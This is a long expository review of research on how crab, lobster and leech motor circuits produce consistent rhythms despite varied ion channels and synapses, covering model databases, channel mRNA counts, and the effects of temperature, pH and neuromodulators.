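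The critics are right that simulations alone cannot show whether real lobsters differ in these parameters. The simulations show that the pyloric rhythm doesn't require one particular parameter set, but lobsters might all use nearly the same one anyway, because their genes specify it or because the circuit has other functions that rule out the alternatives. Excluding that possibility requires measuring the same conductances in many animals.

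How far to doubt a database of model circuits depends partly on how much realism the question needs. Leaving out the VD and IC neurons, for instance, probably doesn't threaten the conclusion. A larger model would have more adjustable parameters, so it would be odd if it allowed only one solution, although the extra cells would also add requirements for the circuit to meet.

A more serious concern is that the model neurons may have been too regular. Prinz and colleagues noted that all of theirs were periodic when isolated, and cited earlier theoretical work showing that seemingly unnecessary synapses can keep a rhythm regular when the neurons are chaotic. Some of their 452,516 successful circuits lacked one or more of the seven synapses and might have failed with less regular neurons. In *Probing the Dynamics of Identified Neurons with a Data-Driven Modeling Approach*, Nowotny, Levi and Selverston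 (2008) recorded from six isolated lobster LP neurons, which typically fired irregularly. The model they fitted to one of these cells was chaotic over a wide range of conditions. The recordings don't show how many of the circuits, if any, would fail with a more realistic LP, but those with all seven synapses would be less at risk.

### Blocking one current in every lobster

Critics also argued from experiment. In *Consistent Dynamics Suggests Tight Regulation of Biophysical Parameters in a Small Network*, Szűcs and Selverston reasoned that if animals balance their conductances differently, removing one conductance should disrupt each animal differently.

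Suppose two PD neurons each need potassium conductances that add up to 10 units. The first has 2 units of the A-current, a potassium current that delays firing, and 8 units of other potassium currents. The second has 8 units of the A-current and 2 of the others. The two neurons fire alike, but a drug that blocks the A-current leaves the first with 8 units and the second with only 2, so their bursts should then look quite different.

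Szűcs and Selverston blocked the A-current in spiny lobsters with the drug 4-aminopyridine. In 12 preparations the pyloric rhythm sped up by 52.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 10.8 percentage points. The PD burst also changed shape consistently. Normally its spikes come faster and faster until the burst ends abruptly, but under the drug the burst began abruptly and tapered off. In other preparations they blocked either the glutamate synapses or the acetylcholine synapses, and the effects were similar from one lobster to the next. None of the three drugs significantly increased the variation between animals. Szűcs and Selverston concluded that lobsters regulate these conductances tightly.

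This is a sensible test, but it doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The hypothesis of varied circuits doesn't predict how much the animals should diverge, so it's hard to say whether a standard deviation of 10.8 points is small. The failure to find a significant increase may also just reflect the small sample of a dozen or so animals. And the experiment mainly tests the current that the drug blocks. Among the five pacemaker models of 2004, four have an A-type conductance of 40 or 50, while their sodium conductances differ by up to a factor of four. Neurons like these might respond similarly to losing the A-current and still differ in other respects.

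Prinz and colleagues had already conceded part of this objection, noting that a circuit also has to work under neuromodulators and that this could shrink the set of acceptable circuits. Vargas and Prinz (2007), in *Does reliable neuromodulation require that neuronal network parameters are tightly regulated?*, tested the idea on all 452,516 circuits. They simulated 4-aminopyridine and, separately, dopamine, and kept the circuits whose period, burst frequencies and duty cycles changed as they do in real animals. Only some circuits passed each test, and those still differed widely in some of their conductances and synapses.

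A consistent response to a drug narrows the possibilities, as Szűcs and Selverston argued, but it doesn't establish that the circuits are alike. The two chewing circuits that respond identically to GPR are a biological example. A lobster's ganglion has to respond properly to dopamine and many other substances, and each requirement could rule out more circuits. Two simulated treatments can't show how many would remain.

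The 2008 recordings of isolated LP neurons give some support to each side. The average interval between spikes ranged from 47 to 204 milliseconds across the six cells, a much larger spread than LP shows inside the circuit. This roughly matches Prinz and colleagues' prediction that the parts would vary more than the output, although isolating a neuron requires killing its neighbours, which may add variation. The cells behaved more consistently when Nowotny, Levi and Selverston injected current. As the current made the voltage less negative, all six went from short, regular bursts to longer ones and then to steady firing. In the model fitted to these data, some parameters could hardly change without spoiling the behaviour, while others could take almost any value.

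Three of the four critics thus reached a mixed answer, at least for one cell type, and wrote that the truth probably lies between fully fixed neurons and almost entirely different ones. The 2004 search had also found one synapse that had to be weak and six that could vary. The remaining disagreement was about how much of the permitted range occurs in real animals. Szűcs and Selverston had named the most direct test, measuring the individual currents of each identified neuron in many animals.

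## How much real crabs and lobsters differ

In *Variable channel expression in identified single and electrically coupled neurons*, Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006) ran a version of Szűcs and Selverston's test on the crab's LP neuron.

### Counting channels in LP and PD

They measured three potassium currents in LP with a voltage clamp and counted the neuron's messenger RNA (mRNA) for particular channels. An mRNA is a working copy of a gene that a cell reads to build a protein, so a cell with more mRNA for a channel is probably making more of that channel. The usual counting method, quantitative PCR, converts the RNA to DNA and roughly doubles the DNA in each round until it reaches a set amount. If one neuron's sample reaches that amount two rounds sooner than another's, it started with about four times as many copies.

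Each of the three currents varied two- to fourfold between crabs, and so did the mRNA levels. A fold range is the largest value divided by the smallest, so a single bad measurement can inflate it, and a small sample tends to miss the extremes. Marder says in a keynote address, *Variability, Homeostasis and Compensation in Rhythmic Motor Networks*, that the currents were measured in eight or nine crabs. She also describes two crabs whose LP voltage traces looked almost identical when superimposed, although their calcium-activated potassium currents differed.

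Marder recalls that biophysicists had commonly found ranges like this in most cell types and had always attributed them to experimental error. Twenty years earlier, she says, most experimental neuroscientists would have guessed that a neuron keeps its channel numbers within about 5%.

Each crab has two PD neurons, which made it possible to check whether measurement error caused most of the variation. If it did, two PD neurons from one crab should differ about as much as two from different crabs. Schulz and colleagues found that neurons from the same crab were much more alike, at least for two genes. One was *shal*, which codes for the channel behind the A-current, and the other codes for the channel behind I_H, an inward current that inhibition turns on. In a review of electrically coupled circuits, Otopalik and colleagues report a three- to fourfold range for I_H across crabs and a close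 match between the two cells of each pair.

This rules out random error in individual cells as the main cause. It is weaker evidence against errors that affect a whole preparation, such as RNA breaking down during a long dissection, because those would alter both PD neurons in a similar way.

### Channels that rise and fall together

In *Quantitative expression profiling of identified neurons reveals cell-specific constraints*, Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2007) extended the counts to six channel genes in six types of neuron. Besides *shal* and the gene for I_H, they measured two genes for delayed-rectifier potassium channels (*shab* and *shaw*), one for the fast sodium channel and one for a calcium-activated potassium channel.

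Many of the genes varied together. In LP, crabs with more I_H mRNA also tended to have more *shal*, *shab* and *shaw* mRNA. In PD, six of the fifteen possible pairs among six genes were correlated, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one at the usual 5% threshold. The set of correlated pairs differed between cell types. *shab* and the sodium channel gene varied together in the GM neurons but not in any other type studied, according to *Modeling the Influence of Ion Channels on Neuron Dynamics in Drosophila*.

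Similar patterns appear outside the stomach. Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues (2009), in *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, counted mRNA copies of eight channel genes in the large motor neurons that drive the crab's heartbeat. They found that mRNA levels varied three- to ninefold and that the levels of many pairs of genes were correlated.

So the conductances seem to vary widely but not freely, as in the five LP models chosen for the 2004 search.

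### What a fixed ratio achieves

A correlation between two channels might help a neuron keep its characteristic activity, or it might be a by-product of how the cell makes channels. Hudson and Prinz tested the first possibility in *Conductance Ratios and Cellular Identity* (2010), using the 2003 database of model neurons.

Researchers grouped the model neurons by their activity, for instance as silent, regularly spiking or regularly bursting, and then divided the bursters by duty cycle. Within each group, they plotted each pair of conductances. Among bursters with a duty cycle between 0.1 and 0.2, the slow calcium conductance and the calcium-dependent potassium conductance rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.63. The same bursters tended to have a high delayed-rectifier conductance and a low leak conductance, but these two were almost uncorrelated (0.006). The models' clustering in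 one corner of that plot is easy to mistake for a correlation.

They then ran the test in reverse, drawing a boundary around a correlated band and collecting every model in the database that fell inside it, whatever its activity. Suppose 10% of all models are a particular type of burster, but 30% of the models inside the band are. Staying inside the band would then triple a neuron's chance of being the right type, but it would still be the wrong type 70% of the time.

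The bands generally raised the chance of the right activity. A fixed ratio worked best when one or two features defined the cell type, and its effect was less clear when a cell had to meet several requirements at once, as real neurons do. Taylor, Goaillard and Marder had built a population of LP models that matched nine measured features of the living cell, and found no strong linear correlations between the models' conductances. Evidently a neuron can behave like LP without the ratios that LP neurons in crabs seem to keep.

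In the database of models, 32% of the correlations were negative, meaning that one conductance rose as the other fell, whereas experimenters had found only positive correlations in animals. Hudson and Prinz expect negative correlations to turn up in animals too. They point out that 80% of the correlations in the models involved a calcium conductance, which is difficult to measure in real neurons.

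Differences in cell size or RNA recovery could partly explain why only positive correlations were found. A large neuron needs more of every channel, and a neuron whose RNA is recovered efficiently will seem to have more mRNA from every gene. Either effect would push all the pairs towards a positive correlation. These effects can't explain everything, because they should link the sodium channel and *shab* in every cell type, not just in GM. But they could strengthen the positive correlations and mask weak negative ones.

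### Synapses, currents and rhythm in the same crabs

In 2009, Goaillard, Taylor, Schulz and Marder measured several of these quantities in the same animals and compared them with the rhythm each animal produced. They recorded 137 cycles of the pyloric rhythm from each of 69 crabs before putting an electrode into any neuron. Each crab's rhythm was steady, with a standard deviation averaging 1.5% of its period, but the periods ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds between crabs. The phases varied much less between crabs, and even the most variable, the phase at which PY starts firing, had a standard deviation of only 0.05 of a cycle.

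They then held LP at a series of voltages while the rhythm continued, and measured the current that flowed when the pacemaker kernel inhibited it. This current has two parts, which they separated by their reversal potentials, about −70 millivolts for AB's glutamate and −90 for PD's acetylcholine:

I = g_AB (V + 70) + g_PD (V + 90)

The total is zero when

V = −70 − 20p, where p = g_PD / (g_AB + g_PD)

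The combined reversal potential ranged from −72.7 millivolts in one crab to −85.2 in another, so PD's share of LP's inhibition ranged from about 14% to 76%. By this estimate, the main source of inhibition was AB in some crabs and PD in others.

Goaillard and his colleagues also measured I_MI in LP, the inward current that several peptides share, by puffing on a saturating dose of CCAP.

| Quantity | Crabs | Mean | Standard deviation as % of mean |
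|---|---|---|---|
| Pyloric period | 69 | 0.90 s | 18.8% |
| AB's synapse onto LP | 22 | 97 nS | 32.5% |
| PD's synapse onto LP | 22 | 57 nS | 40.5% |
| Both synapses together | 22 | 154 nS | 18.9% |
| Peak I_MI in LP | 15 | 3.19 nA | 38.6% |

The two synapses together vary less than either does alone, because crabs with a strong AB synapse tended to have a weak PD synapse (a correlation of −0.46). The standard deviation of their sum was 29 nanosiemens, compared with about 39 if the two had varied independently. Goaillard and colleagues take this as evidence that the crab coordinates the two synapses and holds the total roughly constant.

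The method used to separate the AB and PD synapses could itself produce part of the trade-off between them. A one-millivolt error in the reversal potential shifts 5% of the total conductance from one synapse to the other, making one look stronger and the other weaker. Goaillard and his colleagues repeated the analysis with other plausible reversal potentials and report that their main results held, but they did not list the trade-off among those results.

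A stronger PD synapse correlated with a later start for LP (0.77), as one would expect from Eisen and Marder's experiment. In that experiment, exciting the PD neurons prolonged the inhibition in PY and delayed its burst. So here a difference between crabs has the same effect as an experimental change within one preparation.

Crabs with more I_MI started their LP burst later (0.75), even though I_MI excites LP and should make it start earlier. Goaillard and his colleagues suggest that I_MI partly compensates for the PD synapse. Crabs with a strong PD synapse also tended to have a large I_MI (0.56), and if the synapse delays LP by more than I_MI advances it, LP will start late in crabs where both are strong.

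If so, the link between I_MI and late firing should vanish or reverse among crabs with equally strong PD synapses. The three published correlations allow a rough check:

(0.75 − 0.77 × 0.56) / √((1 − 0.77²)(1 − 0.56²)) ≈ 0.60

The correlation weakens from 0.75 to 0.60, which suggests that the PD synapse is not the whole explanation. This doesn't refute the compensation idea, because the correlations come from overlapping samples of 15 and 22 crabs, and an imprecise measure of the PD synapse would leave some of the correlation in place.

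Channel mRNA followed a different pattern. In 11 crabs, LP neurons with more mRNA for I_H started firing after a longer delay in seconds (correlation 0.77) and left longer gaps between spikes (0.81). Results for *shal* were similar, but neither gene correlated significantly with LP's phase. In PD, *shal* correlated strongly with the period of the rhythm. Five of the eight crabs had measurements for both PD neurons, and the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.96 for all 32 ways of choosing one cell per crab. Crabs with more *shal* had slower rhythms, which makes sense because the A-current delays the start of a burst.

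That last result complicates the case for degeneracy. If *shal* in PD predicts the period this well, much of its variation between crabs shows up as a faster or slower rhythm. If researchers count crabs with different periods as having the same rhythm, several-fold variation in a channel will seem to have no effect, even though part of its effect is on the period. However, the correlations come from few animals, and I_H in PD was significantly related to period in only a quarter of the 32 combinations.

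The relationship between inhibition and LP's timing may differ in lobsters. Rabbah and Nadim reported in 2007 that in the spiny lobster, LP started *earlier* when inhibition from AB or PD was stronger. Goaillard and his colleagues attributed the disagreement to the species or the design of the experiments.

### Neurons with different branches

The shape of a neuron also varies. Otopalik and colleagues filled one GM neuron in each of 14 crabs with fluorescent dye and traced its branches in three dimensions. A typical cell had 8 to 9 millimetres of branches, excluding axons, and around 150 branch points. Both figures had a standard deviation of about 40% of the mean. Most cells had three to five axons, which left from a single branch point in some crabs and from separate parts of the tree in others.

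The branches don't take the shortest route either. The path from the cell body to a branch tip was on average 2.1 times as long as a straight line between them. Some detour is normal even in an efficient design, because branches that share a trunk use less cable overall, but a ratio of two suggests that these neurons don't have to keep their wiring short.

These differences might be expected to matter, since a voltage signal fades as it travels along a branch. In a long, uniform cable, a steady voltage falls with distance x as

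V(x) = V(0) exp(−x/λ)

where λ, the length constant, is the distance over which the signal falls to 37% of its starting value. If λ were 0.2 millimetres, the crabs with longer branches would receive much weaker signals from the tips.

To estimate λ, Otopalik and colleagues bathed the ganglion in glutamate locked in an inactive form and used brief flashes of ultraviolet light to release it at chosen points. Each flash opened inhibitory channels on a small stretch of branch, and electrodes in the cell body recorded the response. The researchers then measured the apparent reversal potential, which is the cell-body voltage at which the response changed sign. If signals faded badly along the branches, this voltage would be more extreme for more distant sites. In ten neurons, it varied by an average of only 4% across sites between 0.1 and 0.8 millimetres from the cell body.

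That implies a length constant of more than 1.5 millimetres. At 0.45 millimetres, the average distance from cell body to tip, a steady signal would keep at least exp(−0.3), or 74%, of its size. In a real branch it would keep more, because current can't flow past the closed end. A GM neuron can therefore grow in many shapes without much effect on the slow, graded signals that carry most of the communication in this ganglion.

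These findings may not apply to fast signals, because Otopalik and colleagues had blocked spikes, and earlier recordings had shown that fast signals fade more than slow ones in these neurons. The study also covered only one cell type. Still, the two kinds of variation need different explanations, because the several-fold differences in channels and synapses may need other parts of the circuit to compensate, whereas the differences in branching seem largely harmless without compensation.

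Marder also compares a PD neuron in a juvenile lobster with one in an adult, which is far larger and must have many more channels. Yet the rhythm has about the same period in both age groups, and most of the phases are very close. A growing lobster must therefore pass through a long series of different circuits while keeping the rhythm.

### Messenger RNA and a crab's recent history

Much of the evidence for correlated channels comes from mRNA, which measures working channels only indirectly. Schulz and colleagues found that in LP, the amount of mRNA closely matched the measured current for the A-type and calcium-activated potassium channels. In spiny lobsters, the A-current rises in proportion to the number of *shal* mRNA copies. The match is less certain for other genes and other cell types. A neuron can also modify its channels after building them, or place them in different parts of its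 branches. Membrane proteins last from minutes to weeks, so the mRNA in a cell when it is sampled may not correspond to channels the cell made earlier.

Modulators make differences between animals harder to interpret. According to *Neuromodulators, not activity, control coordinated expression of ionic currents* (2007), the coordination between currents in the crab's pyloric neurons depends on modulatory input. Hudson and Prinz summarise the result for PD neurons, where the correlation between the A-current and I_H survived the removal of that input but two others involving potassium currents did not. Two crabs could therefore have different channel ratios because their blood contained different hormones over the previous days, rather than because of a lasting difference between their neurons.

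The 2009 preparations also differed in their inputs. Most had both inferior oesophageal nerves intact, but some had one or neither. The average periods of the three groups were between 0.88 and 0.97 seconds, and did not differ significantly. Goaillard and his colleagues were more careful with I_MI. They measured it after about two hours without any natural source of CCAP, and blocked spikes to stop most release of other modulators. They acknowledge that the chemical pathways linking the peptide's receptors to the channels could still have been in different states.

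These were wild crabs that had spent years in the Atlantic, so they differed in both genes and experience. Genes are probably not the whole cause of the variation, because neurons of the same type also vary several-fold in genetically identical mice.

An experimenter can also measure each ganglion only once, because the dissection kills the crab, so the data can't show whether a crab with a large potassium current in LP would still have had one a month later. Marder suspects that each animal's values change over time within a permitted range. If so, some of the variation between crabs is the same variation that a single crab would show over its life. The circuits would still differ when measured, but it would be misleading to say that each crab has its own solution.

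### Leech hearts

The medicinal leech is the strongest counterexample to the idea that individual animals produce one standard output in different ways. Interneurons inhibit the motor neurons that drive the leech's hearts, and the timing of the motor neurons' bursts varies from one leech to the next. *Output variability across animals and levels in a motor system* reports such individual differences in the pattern generator, the motor neurons and the hearts.

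Günay, Doloc-Mihu and colleagues (2019), in *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit*, asked why the timing of motor neuron firing differs from one leech to another. They used recordings from six leeches of the firing of four interneurons and two motor neurons, and of the strengths of the synapses between them. They fed each leech's recorded interneuron spikes into a computer model of its motor neurons, and a search program adjusted the model until it met 18 criteria.

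1. They fixed the synapses at the average strengths measured in that leech and let the program vary only the motor neurons' own conductances and the electrical coupling between them. Few models worked, and those that did failed when given another leech's inputs and asked for that leech's output.
2. They let the synaptic strengths vary too, within the error of the measurements. The program found working models much more often. The same motor neurons now also worked for other leeches, once the synapses were adjusted to suit each animal.
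3. They altered the pattern of synaptic strengths and tried to restore the timing by changing the motor neurons' own conductances. This failed.

They conclude that the relative strengths of these synapses must differ between leeches, but the motor neurons' intrinsic conductances need not. The third step is evidence against any general rule that a neuron can make up for a changed synapse by adjusting its channels.

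But nobody had measured the intrinsic conductances in those six leeches. "Need not" is a claim about what is possible, like the one Prinz and colleagues could make from their 2004 simulations, and it leaves open whether leech motor neurons actually vary. The search criteria may also have favoured the synapses. Günay and colleagues allowed a model's firing rate to miss its target by up to 7 spikes per second, when the real rates averaged about 7, so the search could hardly detect conductances that mainly affect firing rate. One of the main measures of timing was the difference in phase between two motor neurons, which does not change if both fire later by the same amount.

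The leech motor neurons also have a simpler role than LP. They follow a rhythm set by other cells, whereas LP feeds back onto the pacemaker and helps shape the rhythm it follows. The findings on phase, however, are fairly similar in the two animals. In the crabs studied in 2009, LP's phase varied with the strength of the synapses onto it but showed no significant relation to its mRNA for *shal* or I_H.

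## Heat, acid and modulators: what happens when differently built circuits are disturbed

Szűcs and Selverston looked for hidden differences between lobsters by blocking one type of current or synapse at a time. Heat changes every conductance at once, and acid changes many. Circuits from different crabs that behave alike in cool, ordinary saline may therefore behave differently when the saline gets hot or acidic enough, much as the hormone CCAP revealed a difference between the two versions of the chewing circuit.

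### Why warming is a hard test

The crab *C. borealis* is cold-blooded, and in shallow summer water its surroundings can range from 8 to 24 °C within a day. Biologists describe how strongly a process depends on temperature by its Q10, the factor by which it grows when the temperature rises by 10 °C. If R₀ is the rate at temperature T₀, the rate at temperature T is

R(T) = R₀ × Q10^((T − T₀)/10)

If every process in the circuit had the same Q10, warming would speed the rhythm up without changing its shape, like a film played faster. But Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010), in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, measured different values for two currents in the LP neuron. The conductance of the A-current, which delays LP's rebound after inhibition, had a Q10 of 1.90. The conductance of I_H, which hastens the rebound, had a Q10 of 3.13. Starting from 11 °C,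 the ratio of I_H to the A-current therefore grows by a factor of

(3.13/1.90)^1.2 ≈ 1.8 at 23 °C

(3.13/1.90)^2 ≈ 2.7 at 31 °C

These figures are rough, because each Q10 has a standard error of about 0.45 and the second line goes beyond the temperatures at which Tang and colleagues measured the currents. But they show why a mismatch that a circuit tolerates at 23 °C could break it a few degrees higher.

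### The working range

Tang and colleagues warmed seven preparations from 7 to 23 °C with the forward ganglia attached. The pyloric rhythm sped up about fourfold, from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, but the phases hardly changed. The Q10s of the five phases they measured were between 0.94 and 1.04, and none differed significantly from 1, the value for a quantity that doesn't depend on temperature.

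LP's voltage traces from different temperatures nearly coincided once Tang and colleagues had stretched them to the same length, but the currents behind them changed. With LP held at −60 millivolts, the inhibitory current had a Q10 of 2.29, which makes it nearly four times as large at 23 °C as at 7 °C. LP's membrane also became about twice as leaky with warming, so a given current had less effect on its voltage. That offsets only part of the increase, and they concluded that other processes must help keep the voltage the same.

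They suggest that the phases stay constant because processes with opposing effects speed up together. Stronger inhibition, for instance, turns on more I_H but also makes more of the A-current available. They tested this in 1,304 computer models of LP, each with different maximal conductances. When they sped up the inhibition but left LP's own currents unchanged, LP typically fired later in the cycle at high temperatures. Giving I_H and the A-current their measured Q10s reduced the delay. LP's phase stayed most constant when all of its currents had Q10s of about 2, close to that of the rhythm.

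The pacemaker kernel helps the circuit keep its phases constant as temperature rises. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) isolated the kernel with drugs and found that warming sped it up, just as it does the whole circuit, but didn't change its duty cycle. LP and PY therefore receive inhibition that already lasts a fixed fraction of the cycle.

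Removing a single current disrupts the timing of the pyloric rhythm. Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response*, blocked I_H with caesium. LP then started and stopped firing earlier in the cycle at 11 °C, and earlier still as they warmed the ganglion to 21 °C. Caesium acts on every neuron in the ganglion, and the PD burst also ended earlier in the cycle, which would release LP sooner. This could explain why LP fired earlier even though losing I_H, which hastens LP's rebound, would be expected to delay it.

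A neuron that bursts at one temperature doesn't necessarily have this stability. Tang and colleagues made 1,270 model neurons that all burst at 23.5 °C but had different maximal conductances, then ran them at temperatures down to 7 °C. They gave the opening and closing of every channel a Q10 of 2. Only 60.5% of the models burst at every temperature and sped up steadily with warming. Some of the others slowed down as they warmed, and one switched from steady firing to bursting and back, then to bursting again. Of the models that met both conditions, 68.5% also kept a roughly constant duty cycle, or about 41% of the original set.

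The models failed even though all their channels had the same Q10, probably because warming sped up the channels without increasing their conductances. The time a membrane takes to charge depends on those conductances, so it did not shorten as the channels sped up.

### Above 23 °C

Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, tested how the circuit fails when heated. They kept 11 crabs at 7 °C, 9 at 11 °C and 12 at 19 °C for at least three weeks, then warmed each isolated nervous system in steps of 4 °C, up to 31 °C in most cases. The three groups behaved almost identically up to 23 °C. Above that, most preparations lost their rhythm, or "crashed", at different temperatures and in different ways.

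In one preparation, PD and PY kept bursting while LP fell nearly silent. In another, PD and LP fell silent while PY fired steadily. Others alternated between normal rhythm and failure, or produced the irregular bouts of activity typical of a ganglion that has lost its inputs. A few kept a good rhythm up to 31 °C.

Heat damage doesn't explain these failures, because Tang and colleagues analysed only preparations whose rhythm returned at 11 °C. They also took one preparation to 31 °C, cooled it to 27 °C until it recovered, and heated it again. The second crash closely resembled the first. This suggests that the form of the crash is a consistent feature of the preparation, although it is only one published example.

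Tang and colleagues took the variety of crashes as evidence that the circuits had different parameters. Isolated parts of the circuit also responded differently to heat. Rinberg and colleagues saw some pacemaker kernels speed up above 23 °C, some slow down and many stop. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range* (Marder, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) describes 15 LP neurons with most of their inhibition blocked. Most of these neurons fired faster as the temperature rose to 23 °C, but beyond that many, though not all, slowed or fell silent.

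It is reasonable to infer from different crashes that the circuits differ, but the crashes reveal little about how much they differ, because small differences have large effects in a system close to failure. Suppose a circuit crashes when the ratio of I_H to the A-current passes some limit, and that the ratio grows with temperature as calculated above. A crab that starts with a ratio 10% higher than another's would reach the limit at a temperature about 2 °C lower, and one that starts with twice the ratio would reach it about 14 °C lower. Under these assumptions, crabs that crash within a few degrees of one another could have very similar ratios, even if their individual conductances differ several-fold.

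Different Q10s could also produce different crashes in circuits with identical conductances. Tang and colleagues argued in 2010 that Q10s should vary less between animals than channel numbers do, because a channel's Q10 depends mainly on the protein's structure, which evolution has fixed. Reviewers of *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, a study of a model with 37 conductances and 14 Q10s, called variation in Q10 between individuals a "critical yet dubious assumption". If they are right, differences in conductance are the more likely cause of the varied crashes.

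### Recent history and the living crab

The temperatures a crab has recently lived at also affect the temperature at which its circuit fails. In the 2012 experiments, crabs kept at 7 °C had less regular rhythms at 31 °C than crabs kept at 11 or 19 °C. In the winter of 2011–12, the sea where the Brandeis laboratory's crabs came from was 6 to 8 °C warmer than usual. Marder and colleagues report that four preparations from these crabs crashed only at 36 or 37 °C, after their rhythms had reached up to 7 cycles per second. In the next two years, crash temperatures were lower again.

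In *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*, Stein, Torres and colleagues (2023) studied acclimation in two shore crabs, the Asian *Hemigrapsus sanguineus* and the European *Carcinus maenas*. They kept the animals at a set temperature for at least two months, then cooled and heated the isolated nervous system until the pyloric rhythm failed at both low and high temperatures. The table gives means and standard deviations for crabs from Helgoland, in the North Sea.

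| Species | Kept at | Cold failure | Hot failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H. sanguineus* | 15 °C | 1.6 ± 0.8 °C | 31.7 ± 3.0 °C |
| *H. sanguineus* | 25 °C | 4.0 ± 1.1 °C | 37.4 ± 1.3 °C |
| *C. maenas* | 8 °C | 1.2 ± 1.4 °C | 33.4 ± 2.2 °C |
| *C. maenas* | 15 °C | 1.8 ± 0.5 °C | 37.4 ± 1.1 °C |

Warmth raised the upper limit by 4 to 6 °C. It also raised the lower limit in *H. sanguineus*, so those crabs lost some cold tolerance. *C. maenas* caught in Spain, where the water averaged 15 °C, resembled the Helgoland crabs that had spent two months at that temperature.

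After warm acclimation, the spread in the high temperatures at which the circuits failed roughly halved in both species. With 8 to 10 animals per group this could be chance, but it would also be expected if part of the variation between crabs came from recent experience and a shared environment made them more alike. Tang and colleagues bought their crabs between 2006 and 2010, so the animals had lived through different winters. Three weeks in a tank may not have erased the effects of those winters, although they cite evidence that most crustacean processes settle within two weeks, and crabs kept for up to six weeks gave consistent results.

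The shore crabs also show that constant phases aren't universal. In *H. sanguineus*, warming made the PD burst end earlier in the cycle and the PY burst start earlier and last longer. The rhythm slowed between 21 and 28 °C, whereas in *C. borealis* it keeps speeding up. Stein and colleagues suggest that the changed phases may help the stomach filter food at different temperatures. If so, constant phases are too strict a test of whether the circuit is working in some crabs.

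In a living *C. borealis*, the stomach seems to fail at lower temperatures than the isolated circuit. For *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms* (2019), Kushinsky, Morozova and Marder glued infrared sensors to the crabs' shells to detect muscle movements beneath, then warmed the animals from 11 °C over one and a half to two hours. In nine animals, the pyloric movements became irregular at an average of 19.1 °C (standard deviation 2.8 °C). The heart, recorded in 12 animals, lasted until 25.0 °C. Kushinsky and colleagues point out that a crab can survive for weeks without eating but not for long without circulating its blood.

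These sensors measured movement, so the neurons may have kept their rhythm after the muscles stopped following it. Marder and colleagues note that the junctions between crustacean nerves and muscles are very sensitive to heat. Sensory feedback and hormones, which are absent in the dish, could also matter. Whatever the cause, a crab whose stomach stops near 19 °C gains little from a pyloric circuit that works at 27 °C. Natural selection would then have done little to make circuits behave alike at the temperatures where they crash so differently.

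### Acid and alkali

Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, changed the acidity of the saline in 15 stomatogastric preparations and 15 preparations of the cardiac ganglion, the nine neurons that drive the heart. Starting from the normal pH of 7.8, they changed the pH by about half a unit every 15 minutes until it reached 5.5 or 10.4. They then let the preparation recover and changed the pH in the other direction.

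Both rhythms generally persisted from pH 6.1 to 8.8, which is about a 500-fold range in hydrogen ion concentration. Haley and colleagues found this surprising because many ion channels change considerably within that range, at least in the animals where researchers have tested them.

At pH 5.5, 14 of the 15 stomatogastric preparations stopped firing. They tended to fail in the same order, with bursts shrinking to one or two spikes before some neurons, and then all of them, fell silent. A disturbance reveals little about the differences between circuits if nearly all of them survive it or nearly all fail. Extreme acid therefore distinguished these circuits poorly, even if their conductances differed as much as those of the crabs that Tang and colleagues heated. The cardiac ganglia were more informative at this pH, because six of the 15 lost some of their rhythm and the others did not.

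Acid disrupted the stomatogastric ganglion more than the cardiac ganglion, while strong alkali disrupted the cardiac ganglion more. The two ganglia use nearly the same set of channel genes, so a list of channel types would not have predicted this. Haley and colleagues suggest that the responses may differ because the circuits generate bursts differently, or because the pyloric circuit relies on inhibition and the cardiac circuit on excitation.

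The pH study describes the variation between animals as "almost certainly" a result of different underlying conductances. The experiment supports this less firmly than the wording implies. Stomatogastric preparations that weakened in alkali were also especially vulnerable to acid, and those with a slow rhythm at normal pH stayed slow at extreme pH. Preparations in generally poor condition, perhaps from the dissection, could show the same pattern. The recording method also affected the results, since neurons with an electrode inside them responded more erratically to pH changes than neurons without one.

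In 10 of the 15 preparations, a pH of 8.8 or above also produced a rhythm like the gastric mill rhythm, without the stimulation that rhythm usually needs. The saline had evidently excited sensory or projection neurons. An experimenter who saw only the pyloric rhythm change would have trouble telling whether the pH had acted directly on the pyloric neurons or whether they were receiving new input.

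### Help from outside the ganglion

In the temperature experiments too, the circuit's inputs warmed along with it. In *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits*, Städele and Stein (2022) built a petroleum jelly wall around the stomatogastric ganglion so they could warm the ganglion while the projection neurons' cell bodies stayed at about 10 °C.

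The chewing rhythm, or gastric mill rhythm, was fragile on its own. In five preparations where it arose spontaneously, warming always stopped it before the temperature reached 19 °C, and in one it had stopped by 14.5 °C. When Städele and Stein started the rhythm by stimulating a sensory pathway, it became irregular at 13 °C and was essentially absent at higher temperatures. But Powell and colleagues had warmed the whole nervous system and seen the rhythm continue from 7 to 23 °C.

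Warming the forward ganglia to the same temperature restored the rhythm. It also made the projection neuron MCN1 more active, and adding MCN1's peptide CabTRP to the saline stabilised the rhythm over a broad range of temperatures. A plausible explanation is that heat makes LG leakier, so the inward current activated by the peptide raises LG's voltage less, and extra peptide compensates.

The pyloric circuit, by contrast, keeps working over a broad temperature range even when only the stomatogastric ganglion is warmed, though it still needs some modulatory input. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* describes earlier experiments in which decentralization made both rhythms less tolerant of temperature changes.

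In a crab, projection neurons compensate for the effect of heat on the chewing circuit. A search through models of that circuit alone would therefore reject many parameter sets that work well in the animal.

### Building circuits with known differences

In the heat and acid experiments, nobody knew beforehand how the circuits differed. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2009), in *Reliable neuromodulation from circuits with variable underlying structure*, set some of the differences themselves. They joined two living neurons into a circuit using the dynamic clamp, which earlier experiments had used to add an artificial proctolin current to single cells.

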